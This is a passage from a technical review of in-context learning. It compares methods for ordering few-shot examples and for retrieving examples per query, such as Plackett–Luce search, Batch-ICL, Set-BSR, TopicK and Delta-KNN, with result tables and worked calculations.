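| GSM8K | 42.6 | 44.3 | 46.4 |

The typical gain in classification was about 3 points. The average is higher because a few unstable combinations of model and dataset gained a lot. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on DBPedia rose from 32.6% to 63.7%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained only 1 to 2 points on each dataset.

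Good orders did not transfer between datasets when Li and colleagues used the best order for GSM8K on MATH, and vice versa. On MATH, the transferred order averaged 14.5%, against 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for MATH's own best. On GSM8K, it averaged 40.0%, the same as a random order. The result was similar for most models, but the test covers only these two datasets, and some of its scores are far below those in the main experiment. For example, a distilled DeepSeek model averaged 16.6% on GSM8K, compared with 68.3% in the main experiment. Changing the model can reduce accuracy just as much. In Lu and colleagues' tests, one order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down.

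A search therefore has to start again whenever the task or the model changes. Testing 32 orders on 250 questions takes 8,000 calls to the model, plus 250 labelled cases that cannot then serve as examples. Lu and colleagues avoided development sets because few-shot prompting is meant for people who have little labelled data.

### Learning which orders are good

Unlike random search, *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses the results of earlier tests to decide which orders to test next. It uses the Plackett–Luce distribution, a standard statistical model of rankings, which gives every example a score and fills the prompt one position at a time. At each position, the chance of picking a remaining example is proportional to e raised to its score.

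Suppose that these exponentials are 3, 2 and 1 for examples A, B and C. The order A, B, C then has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, because A competes with all three examples and B only with C. The order C, B, A has a probability of 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. The search adjusts the scores as follows:

1. Start with equal scores, so that all orders are equally likely.
2. Draw 15 orders from the distribution.
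3. Measure the accuracy of each order on labelled training questions, and keep the best three.
4. Adjust the scores to make orders like those three more likely, and go back to step 2. Stop after 15 rounds.
5. Draw ten orders from the final distribution, and keep the one that does best on separate validation questions.

The simplest version of step 4 uses each example's average position in the three kept orders, counting from zero. The new score is 0.3 times the old score minus 0.7 times that average. If the kept orders are ABC, ACB and BAC, the average positions are 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 5/3 for C. If the old scores were all zero, the new scores are −0.23, −0.70 and −1.17. The chance that A comes first rises from 33% to 50%, and C's chance falls to 19%. Keeping part of the old score stops one lucky round from deciding the outcome.

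Another version finds the scores that would make the three kept orders most probable. A third version combines four Plackett–Luce distributions, because a single set of scores cannot express a rule such as "if A comes first, C should come second". The next table shows the third version's average accuracy on five classification tasks. Random search tested as many orders as the new method and kept the best one.

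| Number of examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original order | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random search | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Plackett–Luce | 74.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original order | 70.7 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random search | 73.3 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Plackett–Luce | 73.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 79.9 |

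In six of the eight comparisons, random search alone provided more than half of the improvement over the original order. The learned distribution added a further 0.2 to 1.9 points. Its advantage was smallest with four examples, which have only 24 possible orders. Much of the advantage came from the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, on which Qwen with 16 examples scored 79.7% with random search and 85.2% with the learned distribution. On film reviews, the two methods scored almost the same.

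Choosing the order by global entropy did no better than the original order on Qwen and about a point better on Llama. This may not be a fair test of the method, because Batorski and Swoboda describe it as favouring orders that make the model confident, whereas Lu and colleagues chose the orders with the highest entropy.

The new method used 1,000 labelled cases per task, four times the number at which Li and colleagues saw gains level off. Batorski and Swoboda list this as a limitation, along with having to repeat the search for each task and testing only small models.

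Sometimes order makes little difference, so searching for a good one doesn't help. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), a trained program picks eight images, one after another, as examples for a model that answers questions about pictures. Shuffling the eight images gave nearly identical results, so the program had learned to choose a good set rather than a good order.

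### Tasks without a fixed list of answers

Entropy scoring works only if the program can list the possible labels. It can do this for a topic classifier with four labels, but not for a maths problem or a summary, where there is no set of labels to compute the entropy over. Batorski and Swoboda raise this objection to several methods of scoring orders, as do Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*.

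One alternative is to measure accuracy, as both development-set methods do. On three maths benchmarks, the Plackett–Luce search beat random search by 0.6 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the number of examples. However, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 40% to 43% on GSM8K with it, while Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model of the same size averaged 59%, so the model might have scored higher with different prompts. This approach also requires answers that a program can check, which rules out most summaries and letters.

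Saglam and Kalogerias instead use the answers already in the prompt. As a model processes the examples, it assigns a probability to every word of their answers. If those probabilities are high, the model has probably understood the task. A score based on them requires neither a list of labels nor any generated text. Saglam and Kalogerias keep the order of the examples fixed and raise this score by making small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model.

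The tests used tasks built from meaningless strings, which a model can solve only by learning from the examples. On a task about recognising formats, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 17% to 36% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 7% to 17%, but Gemma 2-2B's stayed at 7%. Accuracy on several other tasks, such as completing a string, did not change. The method needs extra passes through the model for each query and access to the embeddings, which commercial services usually don't provide.

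### A smooth path through worked solutions

Another way to order examples for open-ended tasks uses only the examples themselves. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with up to 128 worked solutions. They suspected that a model learns more from such a prompt if each solution leads naturally to the next, as in a textbook.

To measure this, they ran each solution through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each solution is a point in space, and an order is a path through the points. At each point, the path turns by some angle, from 0° if it goes straight to 180° if it doubles back. The sum of these angles is the path's curvature. Among random orders of 128 solutions to maths problems, those with less curvature tended to give higher accuracy, and the correlation between curvature and accuracy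 was −0.55. The researchers drew only a few random orders from each set of examples, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Finding the smoothest path is as hard as finding the best order by brute force, so they use an approximation borrowed from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a list of cities:

1. Give every pair of solutions a cost, which is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn there. The estimate is rough, because it depends only on the pair and not on which solution actually comes next.
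2. Build a tour by always moving to the cheapest unvisited solution, then improve it by reversing stretches of the tour as long as this lowers the cost.
3. Cut the tour at its longest link to get a path.
4. Repeat from up to ten starting points, and keep the path with the smallest average turn.

This takes less than a minute for 128 solutions on an ordinary processor. It needs no development set and no calls to the model that will answer the queries, and it produces one order for all queries.

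The table shows results for GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model. The detective task consists of questions about detective novels.

| Task and order | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, original | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Geometry, smooth | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Number theory, original | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Number theory, smooth | 89.3 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
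| Detective novels, original | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Detective novels, smooth | 80.5 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

The largest gain is 5.4 points, and the average across the table is 2.0 points. The average for Qwen3-14B, an open model, is 1.1 points. Chung and colleagues give an average gain of 3.81% in their introduction, but that figure may cover a different mix of models and tasks. The detective scores move in steps of about 0.65 points, which implies a test of 154 questions. The 2.6-point gain on that test is therefore only four more correct answers.

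The smooth order was compared with only one original order, so it might have won because that order was unlucky. Chung and colleagues partly addressed this by building a deliberately jagged order from the same solutions, which kept similar solutions close together but preferred sharp turns. On GPT-5.2, the smooth order beat the jagged one at every prompt length, by an average of 3.3 points in geometry and 2.4 in number theory.

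That experiment used a different embedding model, and the smooth order for number theory was no better than the original order, averaging 89.9% against 90.2%. On that task, the control shows that a jagged order lowers accuracy, but not that a smooth one raises it. The study did not compare the smooth order with the best of 32 random orders, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of a real search this low-compute method captures.

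### Combining one-example prompts

If every example had a prompt to itself, there would be no order to choose. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, turn this idea into a method for answering queries. They compare an ordinary few-shot prompt to training a network on one case at a time, where each case changes how the network responds to the next. Training on a batch of cases avoids this by working out each case's effect separately and averaging them. For four examples, their method works like this:

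1. Run the model on four prompts, each with one example followed by the query.
2. At a chosen layer, record the model's internal state at the last position of each prompt, and average the four states.
3. Run the model on the query alone, and replace its state at that layer with the average.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and produce the answer.

The method takes an average that does not depend on the order of the examples, so reordering them does not change the answer. The tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On an entailment task, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 53.0% with an ordinary four-example prompt to 65.2%, and the standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 6.8 points to 1.9. The larger model gained between 1 and 6 points on five classification tasks. On film reviews with four examples, the method beat 65% of all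 possible orders for the smaller model and 71% for the larger one, so about a third of the orders were still better.

Some of these gains probably reflect weak prompts. The ordinary prompt scored 54.9% on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, hardly better than guessing, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports 96.4% for the same model without any examples. Neither method got above 32% on sorting news into four topics, where guessing gets 25%.

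The method needs access to the model's internal states, and about 300 labelled cases to choose the layer. It is no slower than an ordinary prompt. Classifying the news dataset took 513 seconds instead of 697. Attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, so four short prompts need less of it than one long prompt. The method can also use more examples than would fit in a single prompt. Translation accuracy fell slightly, from 66.4 to 65.9 BLEU for the smaller model and from 67.9 to 67.6 for the larger one.

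The main drawback is that the model never processes two examples together, so it cannot use the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by feeding the averaged state back into all four runs at the next layer and averaging again, so that each example's effect builds on the others'. Repeating this up to four times raised the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews with four examples from 58.8% to 62.1%, but did not improve the larger model's. In that experiment they also chose the best layer for each test question in hindsight, which a real user could not do.

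### Changing what the examples can attend to

A model can also process all the examples in one prompt but keep them separate. Ordinarily, the causal mask lets each example draw on the ones before it. Without further training, *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) changes the mask so that a block of text can draw only on itself and on the shared text at the start, and changes the position numbers to match. It proves that the order of the blocks then doesn't affect the model's output. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) aims for the same result in T5-type models, and for computation that grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

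The best recent measurements come from a slightly different problem, in which models choose among several possible actions listed in the prompt. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) isolated the actions from one another, gave each the same position numbers, and trained the models for two passes through the data. The table shows the models' accuracy and how often rearranging the actions changed their choices.

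| Model | Changed choices, ordinary mask | Changed choices, isolated | Accuracy, ordinary mask | Accuracy, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.3% | 0.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

Both changes were necessary. In Gemma, when the actions were isolated but their positions were not reset, 3.8% of choices still changed. Resetting the positions without isolating the actions made the problem worse, and 12.2% of choices changed. Accuracy did not fall on the main test, but on data from other sources it fell by 0.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B and rose slightly for the other two models.

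Isolation is a drawback when the right choice depends on comparing the actions with each other, and Amit found that the ordinary mask did better on some kinds of decision. Amit did not test few-shot examples, but isolating them would have the same drawback, since the model learns partly from the contrast between the shop's two messages. The drawback may be smaller than when each example has its own prompt, because the query can still attend to all of them.

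### Training a model to ignore order

The remaining approach trains the model, without changing its design, to give the same answer whatever the order of the examples. The obvious way is to fine-tune it on the same questions with their examples shuffled. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, object that such training often lowers accuracy, because a model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. They also object to searching for good orders, because it adds computation and leaves the model just as sensitive to order.

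Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the model answers prompts that contain the same material in several different orders, and these answers form a group. Every answer then gets two kinds of credit:

- Credit within the group depends on whether the answer is better than the others in its group. It favours correct answers over wrong ones to the same question.
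- Credit between groups is the same for every answer in a group. It depends on how well the group did compared with the rest of the batch, so it favours questions that the model gets right in every order.

Neither credit within groups nor credit between groups is enough alone. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, none is better than the others, so credit within the group is zero and does not reward the model for staying consistent. Credit between groups separates the two cases, because a group of identical wrong answers scores poorly compared with the batch. A single setting controls the balance between the two kinds of credit, and putting more weight on credit between groups makes training focus on stability.

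Chu and colleagues report that this training improved both stability and accuracy on classification, mathematical reasoning and answering questions from retrieved documents. They also propose measuring how often a model is consistently wrong, because consistent wrong answers would raise a plain consistency score. Training requires several answers to every question, one for each order, and only people who can change the model's parameters can do it. After training, each query takes no more computation than before, whereas a search for a good order has to be repeated for every new task.

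## How are examples chosen for each query?

The methods in the previous section start from a set of examples that someone has already picked, and most use the same set for every query. In retrieval, a program instead picks examples from the pool for each query, based on the idea that a solved case similar to the query is more informative than an arbitrary one. Retrieval usually beats random choice, but the gain ranges from about twenty points to below zero, and much of the recent work is about what to look for besides similarity.

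### Retrieval step by step

1. Represent the query and every case in the pool in a form that a program can compare. The program does this once for the pool and stores the result.
2. Score every case against the query, normally on the inputs alone because the query has no answer yet.
3. Take the k cases with the highest scores.
4. Arrange them in the prompt, often in order of similarity, and put the query after them.

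The simplest scores count shared words. BM25, a formula from document search, adds up a contribution from each word w in the query:

idf(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the pool case, L is the length of the case, and L̄ is the average length in the pool. The constant k₁, typically 1.2 to 2, limits the credit for repeated words, and b, typically 0.75, limits the credit for long texts. The factor idf(w) gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a word that occurs in n of the N cases. If "French" occurs in 10 of 1,000 questions and "customers" in 400, their weights are 4.6 and 0.9, so a shared "French" counts about five times as much as a shared "customers".

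BM25 can miss examples that express the same meaning in different words. "I was billed twice" and "You took the payment two times" have no word in common, but an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, can place them close together. Closeness is usually scored by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full statement of this method for large language models. Its nearest-neighbour selection, which picks the examples closest to the query, is still the standard baseline.

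### Three near-copies against a varied set

Both kinds of score rate each case separately, so the top three can be nearly identical. Suppose the shop wants SQL for the question "Which French customers spent more than 100 in total, highest first?", and its pool has five solved questions.

| | Solved question | Query words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Which French customers placed an order of more than 100? | 6 |
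| B | Which French customers placed an order of more than 50? | 5 |
| C | Which French customers placed an order of more than 20? | 5 |
| D | How much has each customer spent in total? | 3 |
| E | List all orders, highest first. | 2 |

The three examples nearest to the query are A, B and C. All three show the code for France and the join between the two tables, but none shows how to add up a customer's orders or sort a list. Together they contain only six of the query's eleven words. A, D and E together contain all eleven, and their SQL shows the country code, the join, the sum and the sorting. The model still has to combine these parts, since no example puts a limit on a total, but each part appears in at least one example.

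Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) turned this idea into a score, called Set-BSR, in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*. Each word in the query is matched to the closest word in any of the chosen examples, using the cosine between the words' embeddings, and the score is the average of these best matches. A program builds the set one example at a time, adding whichever example raises the score most. If only exact matches counted, it would pick A first, then D and E, because B and C would add nothing to A.

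### Covering topics instead of words

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, apply the same principle to subject matter. Their method, TopicK, also takes account of what the model already knows:

1. Extract a list of topics from the pool, and have GPT-4o mark the main topics of each case.
2. Train a small network to predict a text's topics from its embedding.
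3. Test the model on the pool without examples, and estimate its accuracy on each topic.
4. Score each case by adding up, over all topics, how much the query needs the topic times how well the case covers it, divided by the model's accuracy on it. Add a term for ordinary similarity.
5. Take the best case, and repeat step 4 counting only the topics that the chosen cases do not yet cover.

One test question asks what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The network scored the query's need for "carnivore", "omnivore" and "herbivore" at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on these topics was 0.72, 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing need by accuracy gives priorities of 1.26 for carnivores, 1.16 for herbivores and 1.06 for omnivores, and the program picked one example about each, in that order. The model's confidence in the right answer rose steadily. But the second example includes the fact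 that herbivores eat mainly plants, which nearly gives the answer away. Retrieval therefore helps here partly by supplying a fact, as when solved SQL questions supply the joins that a new question needs.

The next table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions, and MedMCQA has medical exam questions. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI tests textual entailment. The last two columns cover these four tasks and two more, on science and law. ConE, from Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), picks the examples that make the query's text least surprising to the model.

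| Selection | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MNLI | MedMCQA | Average of six | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.7 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 58.3 | 66.7 | −4.6 |
| Random | 63.5 | 72.8 | 46.4 | 59.2 | 71.3 | – |
| BM25 | 64.1 | 75.7 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 73.2 | 1.9 |
| Nearest by embedding | 65.6 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 6.6 |
| Set-BSR | 67.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 79.3 | 8.0 |
| ConE | 66.9 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 79.4 | 8.1 |
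| TopicK | 68.6 | 81.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 8.9 |

Choosing the examples whose embeddings are closest to the query's gives almost three quarters of TopicK's gain over random choice, and half of that comes from MNLI alone. The more elaborate methods add 1.5 to 2.4 points. With five examples on three tasks, TopicK beat random choice by 6.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 8.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and 7.2 for GPT-4o mini. Embedding similarity alone beat random choice by 2.3, 4.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. All three are small models that newer ones have since replaced.

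ConE has to run the language model on every candidate for every query, which made it 37 times slower than TopicK on QNLI. TopicK is meant as a cheap approximation to it. If a text's topics carry all the connection between an example d and a query x, the probability of the query given the example is

p(x | d) = p(x) Σ p(t | x) · p(t | d) / p(t)

where the sum runs over the topics t. The first two factors in the sum correspond to what the query needs and what the example covers. Kweon and colleagues put the model's accuracy on the topic in place of p(t), which is questionable, because p(t) is how common a topic is and not how often the model gets it right. Dividing by accuracy does seem to help, however. Without it, Llama-3.2-1B's score fell by 1.3 to 1.8 points on the three tasks they checked. Without the rule against repeated topics, it fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

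### Learning which examples help

Similarity and coverage are guesses about what will help the model. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2022) measured it, in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, and trained a retriever on the results:

1. For each training case, make a shortlist of other cases with BM25 or embeddings.
2. Put each candidate alone in front of the case's question, and record the probability that the language model gives to the right answer.
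3. Treat the candidates with the highest probabilities as good examples and those with the lowest as bad ones.
4. Train an embedding model to place the question near its good examples and far from its bad ones.

For a question with one good candidate g and several bad ones b, the training in step 4 minimises

−log [ eˢ⁽ᵍ⁾ / (eˢ⁽ᵍ⁾ + Σ eˢ⁽ᵇ⁾) ]

where s is the similarity between the question and the candidate. The value falls towards zero as the good candidate becomes more similar than all the bad ones. Once training is over, picking examples is as quick as ordinary embedding retrieval. The drawback is that the retriever learns what helps one model on one kind of task, and may need retraining for another.

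Delta-KNN needs no training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-KNN*, used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from people's spoken descriptions of a picture. They first ran Llama-3.1-8B on every labelled description, once with no example and once with each of the others as its only example. The gain from example i on case j is

δ(i, j) = P(right answer for j, with example i) − P(right answer for j, with no example).

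For a new description, the program finds the 13 most similar labelled descriptions, averages each example's gain over those 13, and chooses the examples with the highest averages. Suppose there were only three similar descriptions, and one example raised the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first and from 0.6 to 0.7 on the second, but lowered it from 0.7 to 0.6 on the third. Its average gain would be 0.1. The chosen examples need not resemble the new description, because the program uses similarity only to select the descriptions on which it judges them.

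The table gives accuracy with four examples, two from patients and two from healthy people. ADReSS contains descriptions from 156 people, and Canary contains descriptions from 130.

| Selection | ADReSS, training part | ADReSS, test part | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 62.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Random | 68.4 | 75.7 | 73.1 |
| Nearest by embedding | 69.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| Delta-KNN | 79.2 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
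| Delta-KNN's gain over random | 10.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The nearest examples did worse than random ones on two of the three sets. Everyone describes the same picture, so two descriptions may be similar because they mention the same details, which is weak evidence about either speaker's health. The advantage over random choice held for Mistral-7B but shrank to 1.5 points on Canary for Qwen2.5-7B. It also disappeared on the ADReSS test part when the prompt contained no medical guidance. The researchers chose the number 13 because it worked best on the labelled data, which may inflate the results on the training part and on Canary.

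They also trained a retriever by Rubin's method. It reached 83.3% on the ADReSS test set but only 66.9% on Canary, worse than choosing examples at random. A retriever trained for both similarity and variety got 52.3% on Canary. About a hundred varied cases are probably too few for this kind of training. Delta-KNN takes less computation at this scale, but it compares every pair of labelled cases, so a pool of 10,000 would need 100 million runs. In *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce this computation for models that read images. They precompute gains only for a small, varied part of the pool and weight those gains by each case's similarity to the query.

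### Influence estimates

The same measurements can also produce one good set of examples for all queries. Nguyen and Wong (2023, *In-context Example Selection with Influences*) ran a model on many prompts with randomly drawn examples and recorded each prompt's accuracy on 200 validation questions. An example's influence is the average accuracy of the prompts that include it minus the average accuracy of those that leave it out. If the prompts with an example average 74% and those without it 71%, its influence is +3 points. Each of the 400 candidates appeared in about 30 or more prompts, so that the effects of the other examples would tend to average out.

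On nine tasks with OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, the examples with the highest influence averaged 58.9% accuracy, only slightly better than the 57.5% for random ones. On a task about word meanings, they did 2.3 points worse than random. The measure assumes that an example has about the same effect whatever else is in the prompt, but the earlier results on redundancy make this doubtful. Influence is also averaged over all the validation questions, so it undervalues an example that helps a lot on a few of them. Delta-KNN avoids this by averaging only over the query's neighbours.

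### Examples near a decision boundary

Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026), in *EDGELM*, start from a different objection to similarity. If the nearest cases all have the same label, they strengthen an answer the model was already likely to give, and they don't show what would change it. Their method works on tables and uses five examples:

1. Run the model on the whole pool without examples, and keep the cases it gets wrong.
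2. For each query, rank the pool by similarity and take the two nearest cases. If they show fewer labels than the neighbourhood offers, take the nearest case of each label in turn.
3. Add the three nearest cases that the model got wrong, each with the model's mistake and the right answer.

Step 2 is a mild version of label balancing, like the single swap suggested earlier for neighbours that share a label. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five tasks: finding corrupted cells, matching records that describe the same thing, matching columns, filling in missing categories and spotting anomalies.

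| Model | No examples | Random | Nearest | EdgeLM | EdgeLM's gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.457 | 0.563 | 0.624 | 0.696 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.528 | 0.668 | 0.743 | 0.215 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.492 | 0.562 | 0.608 | 0.674 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.736 | 0.769 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.697 | 0.746 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 0.150 |

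With the two closed models, which were the strongest, choosing the nearest examples gave about 80% of EdgeLM's gain over random choice. With the three open models, it gave 40% to 65%. The paper's claim that EdgeLM equals or beats the best alternative on every task with every model is overstated, because random examples scored 0.524 and EdgeLM 0.502 when Mistral-Nemo filled in missing categories.

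That task is also the most like the experiment in which Wang, Nie and colleagues found that balancing the labels of similar table rows lowered accuracy. EdgeLM barely improved on using the nearest examples for that task with the three open models, and improved by 0.03 to 0.05 with the two closed ones. Its large gains came in finding anomalies and corrupted cells, where the unusual cases are rare and the nearest examples can easily include none of them.

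EdgeLM also changes the format of the examples. The cases from step 3 show the model's own error next to the correction, which no other method in the comparison did. In a separate test, Omidvartehrani and colleagues filled the whole prompt with corrected errors, which beat random examples by 0.05 to 0.30 depending on the task. A comparison with random examples that showed the model's answers in the same way would have separated the effect of the choice from that of the format.

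### A second model as the judge

Another way to score candidates is to ask a model whether each one would help. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, did this with two open decision models, the kind Bodner studied. For each query, they took the 20 nearest labelled cases, asked the decision model whether each would be useful for classifying the query, and kept the four with the highest probability of "yes".

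The table shows average accuracy on five classification tasks, using the smaller of the two decision models, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Model that answers | No examples | Four nearest | Four chosen by the decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.9 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.1 | 73.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 80.4 | 83.9 |

Song and colleagues report a gain of 3.5 to 6.6 points over using the nearest examples. Much of it comes from one task, classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, on which Qwen3-1.7B rose from 72.4% to 92.0%. The gain over random examples is unknown because Song and colleagues did not test them.

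Because the decision model sees each candidate's label, the benefit may come from it working out the query's answer itself and preferring candidates with that label, which the weaker answering model then copies. Having the decision model classify the query directly would help test this, but the study has no such comparison. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as the answering model gets stronger.

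The results on stronger models are consistent with that. Asking a decision model 20 questions per query is slow, so Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate its scores. When this network chose the examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.8 points higher than with the nearest examples, and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 1.0 higher, on up to 500 queries per task. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the nearest examples, 78.5% and 74.8%.

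### Choosing one example after another

A method can also use reinforcement learning to learn from the success of a whole set. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* builds a set in this way for tasks in which a model has to put a number on a picture, such as a person's age. At each step the program looks at the query and the images chosen so far, and adds one more. The reward is the amount by which the new image reduces the model's error:

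reward = error with the previous examples − error with the new one added.

If the model's estimate of an age is off by 9 years with three examples and by 6 years with four, the reward for choosing the fourth is 3. An image that repeats an earlier one gets little reward, so the selection program learns to avoid repetition without an explicit rule. To avoid scoring the whole pool, the program outputs a list of numbers describing the image to look for and considers only the 200 closest images.

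The table shows the average error with Gemma 3 4B and eight examples. Lower is better.

| Task | No examples | Random | Nearest | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in years | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 |
| Beauty of a photograph, 1 to 10 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Attractiveness of a face, 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Quality of ordinary photographs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
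| Quality of artificially distorted images | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Examples chosen by the trained program worked better than the nearest examples on the three tasks with a more factual answer, but worse on the two that were matters of taste. Random examples worked better than the program's choices on three of the five tasks. For ages and ordinary photographs, the model did best with no examples at all. The program was the best choice only for the distorted images.

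*Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhai et al., 2025) describes a program that learns to choose examples for questions about pictures by rewarding complete sets of examples. For each training question, the program draws several sets and gives each a reward of 1 if the model then answers correctly and 0 if it does not. It subtracts the average reward for that question and makes the sets above the average more likely to be drawn. The program learns nothing from a question that the model answers correctly with every set or with none, because all the sets earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning suits examples that work only in combination, but a single reward for a whole set gives little information about which examples helped.

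### Examples for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps. At each step it writes a thought, takes an action such as calling a program, and reads the result. A solved example for an agent is the full record of such a task, called a trajectory, which can be very long. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied which trajectories to retrieve, and how much of each, on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent does everyday jobs, such as sending email or making payments, by writing code for simulated apps.

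Few benchmarks come with such records, so the researchers had GPT-4o make them. It attempted every training task, and an automatic checker kept the solutions that worked. GPT-4o then retried the rest with the solved tasks as examples. The resulting pool held 141 solved tasks, over 95% of the total. For a new task, the program compared its description with those in the pool and put one or two complete records at the start of the prompt.

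The table shows GPT-4o's results on 168 test tasks. The tasks come in groups of three variants, and the third column gives the share of groups in which the agent solved all three.

| Records in the prompt | Tasks solved | All three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One written by hand, the same for every task | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One at random | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
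| One nearest by embedding | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two at random | 58.9 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two nearest by embedding | 63.7 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two chosen by Set-BSR | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

Having any record mattered most. A random one added almost 24 points, and choosing well added 5 to 7 more. The 2-point difference between the last two rows is only three or four tasks. Choosing well had a larger effect on consistency. The share of groups in which the agent solved all three variants rose from 33.9% with two random records to 53.6% with Set-BSR. An agent can solve one version of a task by luck, but it is less likely to solve all three without a reliable procedure to follow.

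Each additional record added around 100,000 tokens of processing per task, because the agent rereads its whole prompt at every step. Gupta and colleagues tried retrieving two smaller units. The first was the subtask. The agent splits the task into subtasks and receives records of similar ones, but it has to plan the split before it has seen any results, and it did worse this way. The second was a snippet, retrieved at every step. The program finds thoughts in the pool that are similar to the agent's latest thought, and shows the action and result that followed each one, together with the next step. It places up to two snippets at the end of the prompt and removes them after one step.

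Snippets added very little overhead and generally helped when the prompt had few or poorly matched records. With two records chosen by Set-BSR, the agent solved 65.8% of the tasks with or without snippets.

### When similar examples mislead

The nearest examples can be worse than random ones, as the Alzheimer's results show, and they can also be worse than none. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B classified 89.7% of film reviews correctly with no examples, but only 58.8% with the four nearest reviews. The examples that the decision models chose lowered the score further, to about 54%. Qwen3-8B fell only from 94.3% to 93.2%, so the loss depends heavily on the model. Comparing selection methods only with each other would not reveal these losses.

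An example that closely resembles the query may also make a model ignore real differences between them. Wang and colleagues, who studied image models, describe a photograph of a dog whose closest match in the pool shows another breed. A model given that match as an example tends to assume that both dogs are the same breed. The same could happen with two customer messages that have nearly the same wording, where one asks for a refund and the other for a repair. The nearest neighbours also pass on any errors in their labels, as Bodner's experiments showed.

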